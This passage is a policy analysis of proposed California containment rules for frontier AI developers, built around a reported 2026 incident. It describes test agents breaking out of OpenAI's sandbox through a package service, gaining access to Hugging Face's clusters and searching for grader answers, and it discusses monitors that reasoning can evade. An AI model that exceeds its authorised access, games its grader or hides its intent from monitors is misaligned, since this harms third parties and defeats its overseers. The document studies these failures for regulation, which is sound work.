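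Even a good standard is hard to write into law. If the statute names a particular edition, the rule becomes outdated unless legislators amend it. If the statute automatically adopts future editions, it gives a private group the power to make law, which courts may not allow. Legislators can avoid both problems by letting an agency choose the standard. Under section 17 of SB 315, Illinois's emergency management agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance that are substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer can opt to comply with a designated federal document, but then violates the Illinois act if it fails to meet that document's requirements. California could give an agency a similar power over containment standards, to use once a suitable one exists. SB 1047 only required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies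 such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Independent audits

Illinois has the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in early July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

Under the engrossed bill, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take limited notes. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces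 the same penalties as one that breaks its framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

An audit can be almost a formality or quite demanding, depending on the duty it checks. The Illinois auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency, and that section leaves the choice of security measures to the developer, so a company with a weak framework could pass. SB 1047 also required annual audits, but its auditor would have checked compliance with the duty of reasonable protection, and so would have had to judge whether the protections were good enough.

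SB 1047 also gave the attorney general access to the unredacted audit report on request, whereas the Illinois text gives state officials the report "with redactions". Cybersecurity is a permitted reason for redacting, so the redacted parts may be the ones that matter for containment.

An auditor who tested the promise of restricted egress in OpenAI's test environment by trying to reach the internet from a sandbox might have noticed that the package service offered a way out, but one who read policies and interviewed managers probably would not have. OpenAI's existing outside audits evidently didn't lead it to close that route. An annual audit could also easily miss both the first attack on the package service and the intrusion into Hugging Face, since they were only about two months apart.

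Of the options for California, an audit would be the easiest to reconcile with OpenAI's stated position. In July Lehane praised Illinois for adding independent verification, but argued that states shouldn't conduct "highly technical reviews" themselves. If California required private audits, it would get independent verification without doing the reviews itself. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement could leave the Illinois act more exposed to a federal challenge than California's or New York's.

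### Two sample clauses

The clauses below are illustrations written for this comparison. Nobody has introduced them as legislation. The descriptive one would join the list of subjects that a framework must cover under section 22757.12(a):

> (11) Preventing its frontier models, during training, evaluation, and internal use, from accessing computer systems in ways the large frontier developer has not authorized, whether or not that access poses a catastrophic risk. The framework shall state how the developer isolates its models, which activities it monitors, and what will cause it to suspend an activity.

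The substantive one would be a new section:

> (a) A large frontier developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent its frontier models from exceeding the access to computer systems that the developer has authorized during training, evaluation, and internal use. The measures shall be appropriate to each model's capabilities and to any safeguards the developer has reduced or removed.
>
> (b) If a large frontier developer has reason to believe that a frontier model has exceeded that access, the developer shall suspend the activity until the developer has corrected the cause.

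Both clauses avoid OpenAI's word "circumventing", which fits Anthropic's incidents poorly. A model that gets through a gap left by a configuration mistake still exceeds its authorised access, even if it circumvents nothing. A developer might try to escape either clause by authorising its models to use everything on its own network, but it can't authorise them to use Hugging Face's network.

The descriptive clause needs the phrase about catastrophic risk because SB 53's frameworks otherwise cover only catastrophic risk. For the substantive clause, legislators would have to add the new duty to the list of failures in SB 53's penalty section. Without that addition, a violation would carry no penalty.

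### The clauses applied to the July intrusion

Suppose each clause had been in force since January, and that both of OpenAI's models counted as frontier models.

The descriptive clause would have required OpenAI to write down how it isolated its models and what it monitored. OpenAI could have kept its sentence about sandboxes and truthfully added that it concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs. A careful reader might then have asked why hacking tests weren't on the list, unless OpenAI had redacted that part. OpenAI would also have needed a rule for suspending an activity, but that rule could have left the decision to the on-call staff. This is roughly how the decision was made on 27 June, when the staff considered suspension unnecessary.

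Afterwards, the attorney general would have had a weak case based on the sandbox sentence, because OpenAI's sandboxes did lack direct internet access and "by default" allows exceptions. The case would have been strong only if OpenAI had promised something specific, such as pausing any test in which agents attacked the company's infrastructure.

The substantive clause would have mattered earlier. In late May one of OpenAI's teams noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. A court might well treat that team's knowledge as the company's, in which case part (b) would already have required OpenAI to suspend the activity and fix the cause. By 27 June OpenAI could hardly have disputed that it knew, because the responders saw agents getting into the research network. A suspension that day would have come two weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

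The days after 4 July are harder to judge. OpenAI rebuilt the package service before it resumed hacking tests, but agents got through it again within a day. On a strict reading, OpenAI broke part (b) by resuming the tests, because it had not corrected the cause. OpenAI would reply that it believed it had corrected it. A legislator who wanted to forgive honest mistakes could write "taken reasonable steps to correct the cause", but that would add another dispute about what is reasonable.

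Part (a) would have produced the longest dispute. The state would have called experts to testify that a careful developer does not run tens of thousands of hacking agents, with reduced refusals and little monitoring, behind a service that agents had taken over the week before. It could also have quoted OpenAI's admission that early signals should have led to a faster response. It probably couldn't have relied on the new controls, because California's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's prevention plan under four headings, and one of them, alignment, falls mostly outside both clauses. If the state had argued that OpenAI should have trained its models differently, OpenAI could have answered that the duty concerned access to computer systems.

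Neither clause would have let an official inspect the test in advance or order OpenAI to stop it. The attorney general could enforce them only by suing later, and the suit could end only in a fine unless legislators also changed the remedies.

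## The case for a legal requirement and the objections

OpenAI tightened its security after July without a new law, so the intrusion alone doesn't prove that California needs one. The case for a legal requirement has five premises:

1. A frontier model can seriously harm outsiders before its developer releases it.
2. Current law does not require developers to protect outsiders against this.
3. Competition makes voluntary protection unreliable.
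4. A state can write a workable rule.
5. The benefits of the rule would exceed its costs.

The first two are fairly secure. The third is weaker for containment than for other safety measures, and the last two depend heavily on how legislators word the rule.

### How much harm an unreleased model can do

The Hugging Face intrusion showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but left open whether such harm is likely to be serious. Hugging Face lost some internal data and a lot of staff time, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI considers the incident an outlier. A sceptic could add that criminals with released models are the bigger danger. Lehane himself warned in August of "ongoing, persistent" attacks by AI systems, and in The Next Web's account the threat comes from open-source models, many of them Chinese. A rule about OpenAI's test environments would not affect those models.

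In July, the agents had administrator-level access to another company's computing clusters. The damage was small only because they used that access mainly to look for clues about a grader. Agents with a task that rewarded deleting data could have done far more damage with the same access.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that models are already superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, according to Fortune (2026). He expected the risks to grow, and to spread to the physical world as models direct robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. He also thought criminal misuse and a model's own misbehaviour were starting to become harder to tell apart. If he is right, the sceptic is partly wrong to treat guarding against criminals and guarding against the model as alternatives.

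### Whether existing law is enough

SB 53 already requires large developers to plan for models that evade oversight during internal use, though only where the risk is catastrophic. A better objection to the second premise is that general law covers what SB 53 leaves out. A company that negligently lets its model hack a third party may have to pay for the damage, and Bonta has sued OpenAI without relying on SB 53's penalties. If he wins the court-ordered changes he is seeking, OpenAI will have something like a legal duty to contain its models, without California amending any statute.

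But that duty would bind only OpenAI, and only after a long lawsuit. General law is also poorly suited to these events. Computer-crime statutes usually require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove when nobody at the company knew what its agents were doing. In a negligence case, a court would have to decide how carefully a developer must contain its models, with little precedent to guide it. A statute could set that standard in advance for every covered developer.

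Some critics consider SB 53 weak even where it applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough." This criticism supports the second premise, but it is also a problem for the proposal to add containment to the subjects a framework must cover, because the state couldn't systematically verify compliance with that requirement either.

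### Whether companies would do it anyway

OpenAI's own conduct is the best evidence against the third premise. In August it slowed work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework required it to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI is also paying for its new monitoring itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson told The Register customers would not bear the cost. OpenAI's recent, humiliating breach also gives it plenty of reasons to fix its sandboxes even without a statute.

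However, one company's behavior in the month after a scandal is weak evidence of how the industry will behave when there is no scandal. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. In the same month, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue without a pause, citing a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders could not easily check.

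People inside the companies say much the same about competition. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". One signatory, at Google DeepMind, told Business Insider that they still thought government needed to step in after OpenAI's pause, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

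These people were talking about the pace of development, not about sandboxes, and competition is a weaker argument for a containment rule than for a pause. A lab that stops training while its rivals continue falls behind. It loses much less by closing a route out of its test network, so it has less need of a law to make its rivals do the same.

The argument still has some force, because secure containment takes time. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks partly because it needed to harden its training environment. A lab approaching a launch date has to choose between running the job in the sandbox it has and waiting for a better one. *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼* (林, 2026) reports a related argument from Anthropic that, without legal minimums, companies may go back on their voluntary commitments when competition intensifies. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office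 similarly described SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

California can put competitors under the same rules only if it can regulate them, which probably covers all the main American companies, wherever they have their headquarters. When OpenAI claimed in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive companies out of the state, Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so moving would not exempt them. (Longterm Wiki reproduces his reply.) A state rule would do little to restrain Chinese developers, and American companies and officials fear that a slowdown at home would let them take the lead. That is a serious argument against a long unilateral pause, but a less convincing one against secure test environments, which also make it harder for a foreign government to break in.

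### Whether a state can write the rule

OpenAI supplied the best objection to the fourth premise. On 15 July, five weeks before the request, Lehane warned against "mission creep" in the states. He wrote that states should not have to manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts with access to classified systems would handle better. A model that can break into hardened systems is one of the clearest national security risks AI has produced, and judging whether a sandbox will contain it requires a highly technical review.

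The two positions are compatible if California sets the duty and leaves the technical checking to others. Requiring a company to keep its models inside its own network is not a national security decision in the way choosing which governments may use Astra would be. California already requires businesses that hold residents' personal information to maintain reasonable security, and it does so without running its own penetration tests.

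But somebody has to judge whether the containment was good enough, even if only in court after an incident. OpenAI's Lehane wrote in September that he would still prefer independent technical assessments to be a federal requirement, but that without federal action California could help set the rules for them. He endorsed two bills to do this, one on qualified assessors and one on standards for AI auditors. This was a considerable shift from his July warning, though it still leaves the technical work to private experts.

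The state will need some expertise of its own to judge those private experts. Ziosi and others argue in a Carnegie Endowment report that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES, which suggests that the state has begun to hire people who know the subject.

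Others object to state rules on principle. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House committee in testimony about state AI laws in general that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development and deprive Americans elsewhere of its benefits. This argument is stronger against rules on what a chatbot may tell its users, since a company might have to build a different product for each state. A developer can train its models in one secure environment and satisfy every state that requires one. A conflict would arise only if two states had incompatible requirements, and neither New York nor Illinois has a containment rule that could conflict with California's.

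Some libertarians also worry about expanding SB 53 at all. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the law's reporting duties may become a formality, with companies filing quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. A containment clause that only required another description could easily become a formality too. A duty to take effective measures would be less prone to this problem, but it would make the law considerably broader.

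### Whether better security would work

A rule that no developer could meet would burden developers without any benefit. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July intrusion, told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that developers can harden their sandboxes, but their agents will be "much more capable in six months" and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find new holes. She compared the July agents, which kept working on the grader after they had the answers, to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it out.

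On this view, a lasting solution has to change what the models are trying to do. OpenAI seems to agree. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, as its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer.

OpenAI has a partial answer to Cotra. In its August post on pacing, it wrote that it expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". If so, defences will improve along with attacks. But the defending model may have the same faults as the attacker. Cotra and her colleagues faced a small version of this problem. They had so much material to analyse in six days that they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't believe it deceived them, but they cannot confirm that.

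Monitoring has its own limits. OpenAI's current system inspects a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Pachocki has acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had also found in earlier research that reading a model's reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior" and can lead the model to hide its intent.

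Still, the failures in July were mostly ordinary. Many workloads shared one credential, agents could exploit a service's internet connection, and staff let a test continue after an alert. A company can fix problems like these without having to win an endless arms race. Even a barrier that only delays an agent by a day is useful, because it gives staff time to notice and stop the agent.

Cotra was not arguing against legal rules either. She told Axios that labs, researchers and governments need to develop minimum standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests, and that the field needs "rules of the road" that someone enforces "uniformly and fairly". Her objection is to a rule that covers too little. If a statute fined companies for bad sandboxes but not for training that rewards cheating, they might move engineers from fixing the training to fixing the sandboxes. Legislators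 could reduce that risk by stating that safer training counts as a measure to prevent unauthorised access.

### What the rule would cost

OpenAI's August post mentions "substantial engineering work" and "great cost and delays" to its research, but the only useful number OpenAI has given is the 20% overhead for monitoring. That figure is measured against the computing used to run the monitored models, not against OpenAI's total spending on computing. If monitored work made up a quarter of the computing a company uses to run its models, monitoring would raise that total by about 5%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its actual share, and it says the overhead varies a great deal between workloads.

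The 20% figure also applies mainly to OpenAI's monitoring request. The cybersecurity request involves engineering work and delay, and OpenAI has published no figure for either. Some of the delay arose because OpenAI was fixing a system already in use, so it had to stop existing workloads and move them to new environments one at a time. A company that built strong isolation from the start would avoid much of that. The delay to products also seems to have been modest. Altman said in August that the pause would affect later releases, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

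The benefits are even harder to estimate. If a containment rule lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would be worth $10 million a year, or $1.25 million to $2 million per covered company, assuming there are five to eight of them. A frontier lab could easily spend more than that on containment. The fifth premise therefore depends on a larger reduction in risk, a disaster much worse than $1 billion, or a steady run of smaller break-ins that the rule would prevent. All of these are plausible given Pachocki's view of where capabilities are heading, but nobody has shown that a rule's benefits would exceed its costs.

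This comparison depends on what the law would add to what companies already do. If every large lab would contain its models well anyway, the law would achieve little and impose little burden. Most of the benefit and burden would come from applying it to companies that lag behind.

### Who would have to pay

The best-known objection to OpenAI's request is that it would protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, a company that specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules would push costs onto independent developers and "smaller upstarts". He listed staff, technology, internal policies and review committees, all of which slow development. He said this could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might still be needed against increasingly capable models.

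OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," OpenAI (2025) wrote in a post on its website. (Press accounts sometimes attribute the line to its letter to Newsom, which makes the same point in different words.)

SB 53's thresholds address most of this objection, at least for now. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds. Affiliates' revenue counts, as Latham & Watkins explains, so a small lab that belongs to a very large company gets no exemption. The table shows who would have to comply with a containment duty, depending on which group legislators chose.

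| Company | If the duty covered large frontier developers | If the duty covered all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trains frontier models, annual revenue above $500 million | Covered | Covered |
| Trains frontier models, annual revenue of $500 million or less | Exempt | Covered |
| Trains only smaller models, whatever its revenue | Exempt | Exempt |
| Builds a product on another company's model | Exempt | Exempt |

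Most of the upstarts Kimura has in mind are in the last two rows. The second row is a lab with rich investors and few customers. It can afford a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so it can probably afford a decent sandbox too. If its model escapes, the harm won't depend on the lab's revenue. There is a good safety argument for covering such labs, but doing so would also bring the rule closest to the moat Kimura describes. OpenAI says it prefers a narrower rule. Lehane wrote in September that frontier safety rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups.

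Thresholds also create problems. Brookings reports a worry that SB 53 creates a regulatory cliff, which may lead companies to stay just under the computing limit or arrange their affairs to avoid the revenue threshold. An expensive new duty would give them more reason to do so. Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies will pass 10^26 operations over time unless legislators raise the limit. The rule could also affect small firms indirectly. For example, a company that runs hacking tests for a large developer might have to meet the developer's containment standards to keep the contract.

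OpenAI would gain a temporary advantage over the other companies clearly covered, because it has already done much of the work that they might still have to do. But those companies include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are richer than OpenAI and can afford containment at least as easily, so the requirement would be unlikely to keep them out of the market.

### OpenAI's lobbying record

None of the five premises depends on why OpenAI made the request, so its motives are a separate question from whether the rule is a good one. OpenAI's record still helps legislators decide how far to trust its claims about cost and how closely to read any text it offers them.

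In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued for federal rules instead. On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, it sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter, which does not name SB 53, mainly proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

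OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code, and it had already committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing, so it was asking California to accept steps it had already taken or was about to take. Under the proposal as written, signing the Code would have been enough, and the state would have had no rule of its own to enforce if a company signed and then ignored it.

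The letter gave three further reasons for restraint:

- States lack the security expertise and access to sensitive information that the most advanced testing requires.
- Burdensome rules could become a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which OpenAI blames for making housing much harder to build.
- Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their American competitors.

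California adopted only a limited version of the main proposal. SB 53 lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting if Cal OES designates one.

OpenAI came to support SB 53 after Newsom signed it, and then backed the New York and Illinois laws, which The Next Web describes as having stronger requirements. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August it called for lifecycle cybersecurity requirements in SB 53. In September it endorsed four more California bills. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them, and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities".

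That explanation is believable, since OpenAI's own models had just hacked another company, but there are less flattering ones. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that the request might also help OpenAI look like a careful developer to regulators and investors. And because OpenAI had already adopted many of the safeguards, it could ask for a legal duty without taking on much new work. More than one of these explanations could be true, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which are.

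Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused AI companies of inconsistency in a Guardian article that The Next Web quotes. He argued that companies that fight "commonsense guardrails" should not complain that the AI race is irresponsible. Less than a year earlier, he noted, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, went further in March, blaming the companies for the race itself because they had stalled meaningful regulation for years, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Neither criticism is a reason to reject OpenAI's request, and someone who agrees with Brundage should, if anything, want OpenAI held to the requirements it is asking for.

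Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, both criticised OpenAI and welcomed its request. He found OpenAI's line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time. He was also tired of hearing about reverse federalism, and wrote that it "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me". But he wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to have OpenAI tell them so. This may be the most useful thing about the request, because a company that builds these models has more authority on the point than an advocacy group. OpenAI also had little to gain from exaggerating how badly its own test went.

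### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have taken a public position on the amendment. All three have confirmed incidents of their own, so they could hardly deny that the problem exists, but they might not accept OpenAI's solution.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and wants legal minimums that companies can't abandon under pressure. For federal rules, however, it favours having the largest developers publish risk-management documents, and it wants to avoid turning the law into a fixed technical checklist, according to 林. These general views suggest it might accept a general duty to contain models more readily than a list of required controls.

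## What happened to the request

California's legislature did not amend SB 53 before its session ended on 31 August 2026, ten days after OpenAI's post. By December, legislators were seriously considering rules that would apply to models before their release, but OpenAI's request on cybersecurity had made almost no progress.

### The last days of the session

SB 53's own record on LegiScan ends with its becoming Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025, so any change needed another bill. California's constitution normally requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before a house passes it. That left legislators about a week after the post to write an amendment and put it into a bill that was already close to a final vote. An urgency bill could have passed after the deadline, but only with a two-thirds majority. (Legislators did this on 1 September for a bill on Dolly Parton Day.)

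The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) for 31 August and 1 September lists bills on chatbots in toys, AI in mental health care and automated decisions at work, but no amendment to SB 53. It covers only Senate bills, so it doesn't rule out a change made through an Assembly bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), published on 7 December, is better evidence that SB 53 had not changed, because it presents the law as it stood when enacted and proposes a new bill to fix the incident reporting rules.

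OpenAI did not push very hard for the requirements in public. In the one week when an amendment was still feasible, it published a letter to Newsom about children's chatbots. It may have done more in private.

### How state officials responded

Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson answered Politico's questions about the post, according to The Next Web. Legislative leaders do not appear to have responded publicly either.

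Wiener later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is debatable because the bill set a high threshold for critical harm, though its audit and shutdown requirements might have helped. On 3 September, Wiener and other lawmakers called on frontier companies to slow AI development, a much larger demand than OpenAI's.

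Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered criticism of the veto by pointing out that he had signed SB 53. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (18 September 2026) reports that he also ordered new safety rules after the incidents and revived parts of the vetoed bill. A governor can give state agencies such orders but can't add a duty or a penalty to SB 53 without the legislature.

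Legislators kept asking questions after the session ended. In late October, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported on a committee hearing with AI executives and experts.

### OpenAI's statement of 9 September

In his statement for OpenAI, Lehane asked for broader monitoring than the August post had proposed, and added a request for a duty to notify victims. He did not repeat the request about internal security controls.

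In August, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security. In September, Lehane wrote that developers should have to monitor for misalignment, which he defined as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or "established boundaries". An agent that broke out of its sandbox without touching anyone else's secrets would fit this definition, but probably not OpenAI's August description.

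Developers would also have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". This is the closest thing to a containment rule in the statement, and it would put the burden of proof on the company. But Lehane did not say who would judge the evidence, and he made the proposal in a passage calling for industry standards, separate from his requests to Congress and the states.

Lehane worded the duty to notify victims more precisely, almost like a statute. Hugging Face would have qualified for prompt written notice. It had already found and contained the intrusion by the time OpenAI worked out what had happened, but it would have learned from the notice who was responsible.

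Notice would be more useful to a victim that hadn't detected the breach itself. Mission Local cites a Reuters report on one possible case, a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. But a company can only give notice of a breach it knows about, so this duty depends on the monitoring.

Lehane described the stronger isolation that OpenAI had adopted for its own research and said a federal law should include "stronger cybersecurity protections", but he did not ask California for them. The simplest explanation is that the session had ended, leaving no state bill to amend. Still, he urged states to keep raising their standards until Congress acted, and he could have offered to support a cybersecurity amendment in the next session.

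### SB 813 and AB 1405

Lehane endorsed two bills on independent verification the same day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The legislature had already passed both, so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to affect the votes.

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. A California State Assembly analysis calls them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond what the law requires. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's AI safety group, sponsored the bill.

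AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described an earlier version of the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute.

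The two laws regulate auditors, but they do not appear to require a frontier developer to hire one, and SB 53 doesn't either. Illinois does require audits, starting in 2028, a year before California must have its registry in place.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing and separate California rules could add to the fragmentation. McNerney argued in a statement that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks itself (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026).

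SB 813 could eventually help with lifecycle security. A verification organisation could attack a developer's sandboxes and report whether they withstood the attacks, even though SB 53 sets no standard for sandboxes. For now, the developer would have to agree to the test.

### The ASSURE Act

The next legislative session opened on 7 December, and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, the same day. The Secure AI Project and Encode, which had both sponsored SB 53, are co-sponsors. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the bill would strengthen SB 53 in several ways:

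- It would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026.
- Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before release.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
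- Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about one.

The summary also says it is "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold. That is more cautious, and probably more accurate, than what Cal OES told the August hearing.

The evaluators are the most unusual part. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, calls them auditors, but the word "evaluators" in the summary suggests that they might test models as well as check compliance. They would depend less on a company's goodwill than the researchers who investigated the July intrusion at OpenAI's invitation. Mission Local reports that those researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had fixed the problem.

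AB 1 would also define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, rather than one with more than $500 million in revenue, as in SB 53. This would bring in well-funded labs with few customers, which SB 53 exempts from its heaviest duties.

Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention a cybersecurity duty. The table compares it with OpenAI's two statements.

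| Subject | OpenAI, 21 August | OpenAI, 9 September | AB 1, as summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity during development | Asked California to strengthen it | Listed for a federal law | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring during training and evaluation | For attacks on third parties | For misaligned behaviour more generally | Not mentioned |
| Notice to the victim | Not in the quoted post | Prompt and in writing | Not mentioned |
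| Reports to government | Not in the quoted post | Federal reporting of other serious incidents | To the state within 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Not in the quoted post | Support for SB 813 and AB 1405 | State-assigned evaluators |

The risk assessments might lead some developers to improve their sandboxes. But the assessments have two problems that SB 53 already has: they concern only catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that running a capability test is not yet internal use.

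The reporting and emergency powers could have made more difference in July. If the new definition of an incident had covered agents attacking their developer's own network, which OpenAI's responders saw happening on 27 June, a report would have been due on 28 June, 13 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Cal OES could then have ordered OpenAI to contain the incident. But it might not have, since OpenAI's own staff, who knew the systems far better, had decided that the test could continue.

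AB 1 is the obvious bill for adding OpenAI's cybersecurity requirements, because it would already amend SB 53 and still has to go through hearings in both houses. Nathan Calvin, whose group co-sponsors the bill, welcomed the request in August. If legislators pass AB 1 in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it.

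### Other bills in the new session

Other legislators are more concerned with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill from Attorney General Bonta and state senator Josh Becker, would cap how much of their computing the largest labs can spend on it. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs. They would have to file monthly safety reports and have them independently verified. Cal OES would adjust the cap every quarter.

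KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package, also introduced on 7 December, with safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A shutdown plan would help with one of July's problems, OpenAI's lack of a quick way to stop tens of thousands of agents at once. The safety standards could include containment, depending on how legislators write them.

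These proposals could make OpenAI's request easier to pass, since a duty to secure test environments looks modest next to a moratorium. They could also take up the time and attention that a technical amendment needs.

### SB 53's annual review

The yearly review that SB 53 requires won't produce a cybersecurity duty, because it covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. An official analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes the Department of Technology's role as advising legislators on the law's scope. Any change it recommended to those definitions would take effect only if the legislature passed a bill.

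The first review, due by 1 January 2027, could still affect who would have to comply with a future containment rule, for example by recommending a lower computing threshold. It will arrive just as legislators start work on AB 1, which proposes its own definition of a large developer.

### The White House accord and federal law

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had since agreed to the first deadlines. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

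It is not yet clear whether those standards will cover security during development. In corporate auditing, "internal controls" usually means the procedures a company uses to check that its staff follow its rules. Those could include a rule for stopping a suspicious test without requiring network isolation. If the standards cover isolation and monitoring during training, the accord could give OpenAI much of what it asked California for, and sooner than any state bill. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them would not face a penalty like SB 53's.

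For the same reason, the accord does not override state law. A federal statute could. The Next Web reports that the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from acting alone. The effect on a California containment rule would depend on whether Congress set a minimum that states could exceed or barred stricter state rules.

Under its strategy of reverse federalism, OpenAI wants Congress to codify the safeguards that states have in common. This could backfire because the cybersecurity provisions in California, New York and Illinois protect only model weights. If Congress copied them and barred stricter state rules, neither federal nor state law would require containment. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in 2025 that a national standard based on SB 53 would be inadequate because transparency alone is not enough.

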